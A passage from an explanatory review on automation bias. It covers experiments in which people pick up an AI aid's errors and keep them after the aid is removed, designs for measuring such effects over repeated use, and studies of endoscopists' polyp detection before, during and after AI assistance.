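| General warning, repeated | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct fell in between, at 20% with the AI and 13% after it was removed, although the two messages gave the same information.

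After the AI was removed, warned people made between a third and two-thirds fewer of these errors than people without a warning. But in the last experiment, the warned group still misclassified 15% of these samples, compared with 6% for the 78 people who never used the AI.

The lack of a statistically significant difference between 15% and 6% is weak evidence that the warning worked, though Vicente and Matute rely partly on it. Their test corrected for comparing every pair among nine averages, so it could detect only large differences. Without the correction, this difference would have been significant. The difference between warned and unwarned people after the AI's removal was also not significant in the same test in the first and last experiments. Better evidence for the warning is that the difference between these groups went in the same direction in all three experiments.

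A warning is easy to give, but it may not be enough in a control room. The Berlin students had also read that their aid could be wrong, but seeing it give a wrong diagnosis protected them much better than the warning did.

### Bias or a bad teacher?

Ordinary learning explains the errors after the AI's removal better than anchoring or confirmation bias. People could anchor on the AI's label while it was on the screen, but the samples they saw afterwards were new and had no label. Confirmation bias might have contributed if people had come to believe that such samples were positive and then saw what they expected, but nobody measured how they examined the images.

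The AI's answers all fit one simple rule, which is to call a sample positive if it is more than about 35% dark. This rule is right for samples that are 20%, 30%, 60%, 70% or 80% dark and wrong for those that are 40% dark. Someone who had learned it would also call an evenly split sample positive.

The phases without the AI included five evenly split samples, a kind the AI had never labelled. In the second 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58% of them in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who hadn't. The figures were 74% and 53% in the third experiment, and 76% and 39% among the medical students. An evenly split sample has no correct answer, so these classifications weren't mistakes, but they suggest that people had learned something general from the AI. The warnings did not clearly change this.

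People may have learned to lean towards one answer when unsure, rather than learning a rule. Two-thirds of the AI's labels in the second experiment gave the same answer, and leaning towards it would produce much the same results.

Vicente and Matute also consider whether people were just slow to start looking carefully again. If so, their errors should have fallen as they got used to working alone. In the third experiment, errors did not clearly fall between the first and second halves of the phase without the AI, although that phase had only 40 samples. Glickman and Sharot (2025) found, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, that people who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves in several kinds of task. This separately supports the explanation that people learn the AI's bias.

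It may have been reasonable to learn from this AI. As with the pump and the valve, people should switch to an independent aid's answer only if the aid is right more often than they expect to be. Someone who knew that this AI was right 83% of the time should keep an answer they were 94% sure of, but switch if they were only 80% sure. During the main task, the medical students never found out whether their answers were right, so they had no good way of knowing how far to trust their own judgement. A trainee whose human instructor had the same blind spot might well make the same mistakes.

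### Measuring an effect that changes with use

People may rely on an aid more as they get used to it, or less as they notice its mistakes. An experiment that tests them once can't show either change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects, each of which compares two groups at the same point in time:

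- The immediate effect compares people who are getting the aid for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had the aid all along with people who are getting it for the first time.
- The global effect compares people who have had the aid all along with people who have never had it. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid with people who have never had it.

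In the second 2023 experiment, the skilling effect was about 13 extra errors per 100 of the 40% samples (18% compared with 5%).

Testing each person both with and without the aid can understate how many errors the AI adds, as the third 2023 experiment shows. Among people who had the AI first, the error rate was 37% with it and 33% without it, an apparent difference of only 4 percentage points. Among those who worked alone first, the rate rose from 7% to 37% with the AI, a difference of 30 points. The average of the two differences is 17 points, but comparing the two groups in the first phase, before anyone had switched, gives 30. The average is too low because people who had already used the AI were still making its mistakes when they worked alone.

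Randomizing whether people see the aid for each decision causes a similar problem. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. When people first get it, they agree with it 10 percentage points more often than they would without it, and long, constant use adds another 30 points. Each extra agreement adds 0.6 correct answers on average (0.8 gained minus 0.2 lost), so after long use the aid raises accuracy by 24 points (0.6 × 40).

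If an experiment shows the aid for only half of the decisions, people get half as much exposure to it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the bias then develops only half as far. Agreement with the aid rises by 25 points rather than 40, and the experiment measures a benefit of 15 points rather than 24. If people instead tire of the aid's mistakes and start to ignore it, the experiment makes the aid look more useful than it would be in constant use.

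To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. A simple version for a plant would use four groups of operators over two months. One would have the aid throughout, one would never have it, one would get it after a month, and one would lose it after a month. Comparing the groups just after the change would measure all four effects, and testing them again at the end would show whether the errors of those who had lost the aid were fading.

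In simulations of growing automation bias, the full design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision did when past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. Researchers who want to know only the global effect can estimate it more efficiently by giving half of the participants the aid throughout and the other half no aid.

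Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, which had a median of 89 decision-makers making 28 decisions each. Every trial gave some people advice repeatedly, but only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed with use or carried over after the advice was removed.

### Following doctors for months

Some studies have followed professionals at work for much longer, but they measure skill at finding polyps (growths in the bowel), not any of the four biases. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, through 5,013 examinations over more than three years. The endoscopists worked without AI, then with software that marks possible polyps, and then without it again.

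The seven less experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before using the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and other factors, the rates before and after AI use did not clearly differ. The six experienced endoscopists' rate stayed between 27% and 28% throughout.

This is reassuring, but a lasting fall of about 5 percentage points would still fit the data for either group. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and no group worked without AI the whole time. The less experienced endoscopists might have improved with practice, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

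The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous polyps in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the following three months, they found them in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. The clinics were still using AI for other examinations, so the study doesn't show what effect remains after AI is permanently removed. It also had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

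Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found instead that training with AI improved endoscopists' later work. But they compared only six people, using past records.

A doctor who finds fewer polyps after using AI may have become less attentive without having learned the AI's mistakes. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which polyps the software tends to miss and check whether doctors who have used it start to miss the same ones. A case study by Kwong and colleagues is more relevant to this question. According to Vicente and Matute, the clinicians in it changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively worked out what the model relied on.

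No study described here follows ship's officers, pilots, air traffic controllers or plant operators through weeks or months of using an aid to see whether any of the four biases grows, fades or persists after the aid is removed.
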